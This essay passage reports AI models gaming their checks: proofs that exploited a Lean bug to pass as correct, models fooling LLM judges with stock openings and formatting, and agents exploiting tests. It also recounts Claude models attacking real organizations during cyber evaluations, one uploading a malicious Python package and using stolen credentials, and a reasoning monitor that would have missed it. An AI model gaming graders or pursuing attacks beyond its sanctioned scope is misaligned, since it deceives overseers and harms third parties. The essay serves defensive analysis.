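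These proofs used a Lean command that searches for a useful next step. If it finds none that completes the proof, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that in the version of Lean DeepSeek used, combining this command with a certain error hid both the error and the warning. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's program received no error or warning, so it counted the proof as correct.

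In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counted at least three affected proofs and concluded that the model had learned to trigger the bug. DeepSeek had presented some of this behavior as an unexpected skill. Its smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one could not, often using functions for infinite quantities that Rute noted can trigger the bug. Lean's developers call it a user-interface bug because nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. A tool that checked whether the theorem was in Lean's list of results would have caught it.

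Models have learned to exploit other models in the same way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes training in which a language model judged each answer by comparing it with a reference solution. The model under training ended up writing only openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which a model adopted headings, bullet points and bold type that made GPT-4o accept wrong answers. Only 6.7 percent of the responses GPT-4o accepted contained the right answer. The problem did not return after the researchers switched to a simpler judge.

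These cases could all have arisen without any intent to deceive, because training rewarded whatever passed the checks, including some wrong outputs. More deliberate cheating also occurs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents often exploit the tests that check their work, and sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models found the Lean bugs because someone asked them to or while cheating in training.

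The most serious recent incidents involved models that could use tools. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each, Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

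In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of these incidents. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The package did its damage by running as software, which is what packages are meant to do, and the model had to register an account to publish it.

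Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. One of the other models stopped its attack once it realized its target was real. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often models would attack anyone in ordinary use.

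One finding does concern passive text. Anthropic tested whether a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too. Nothing suggests that the model wrote these statements to persuade the monitor, and they contained no hidden instructions.

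No takeover through passive output is known, but that is only weak evidence that none will happen. Developers notice false proofs and inflated scores because they check results, but they may not examine every picture or file for an exploit. However, they can rerun a model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did, and retrain it if they find a problem, neither of which is possible with an alien sender.

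### Accepting the narrowest useful format

Users can make such attacks much harder by accepting the narrowest format that serves their purpose:

| Purpose | Format that gives the sender more control | Narrower format |
|---|---|---|
| Using a trained model | A pickle | A safetensors file, with the program code from a trusted source |
| Checking a proof | A Lean project | An exported proof of a statement the user wrote, checked by several kernels |
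| Reading an answer | A page that fetches pictures | Plain text without control codes |
| Getting a grade from another model | Text that other programs act on | A whole number from 0 to 100 |

The grade has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. The exploit that Ney and colleagues wrote in DNA was unusually short but still needed 344 bits. A prompt injection can make the model return the wrong grade, but the grade is too small to deliver an exploit.

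Narrow formats are somewhat less convenient. A safetensors file can't include the code that some new models need, and users who then run code supplied by the sender lose most of the format's security benefit. Plain text is also poor for presenting diagrams.

Data in a safe format can still be false. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, and a theorem about subtraction may not mean what its readers expect. Rute (2025) reports that several problems in one of DeepSeek's own tests were false as written, or true only because their assumptions contradicted each other. Rute also warns of proofs that rest on added assumptions, or on inconsistent conditions placed before the theorem. Someone still has to read the statement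 and the list of assumptions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Model weights and advice are harder to check, because no kernel exists for them. A valid safetensors file can contain a model that gives dangerous medical advice. A plain-text plan for a chemical plant may be safe to display, but engineers still have to work out whether the plant would explode.
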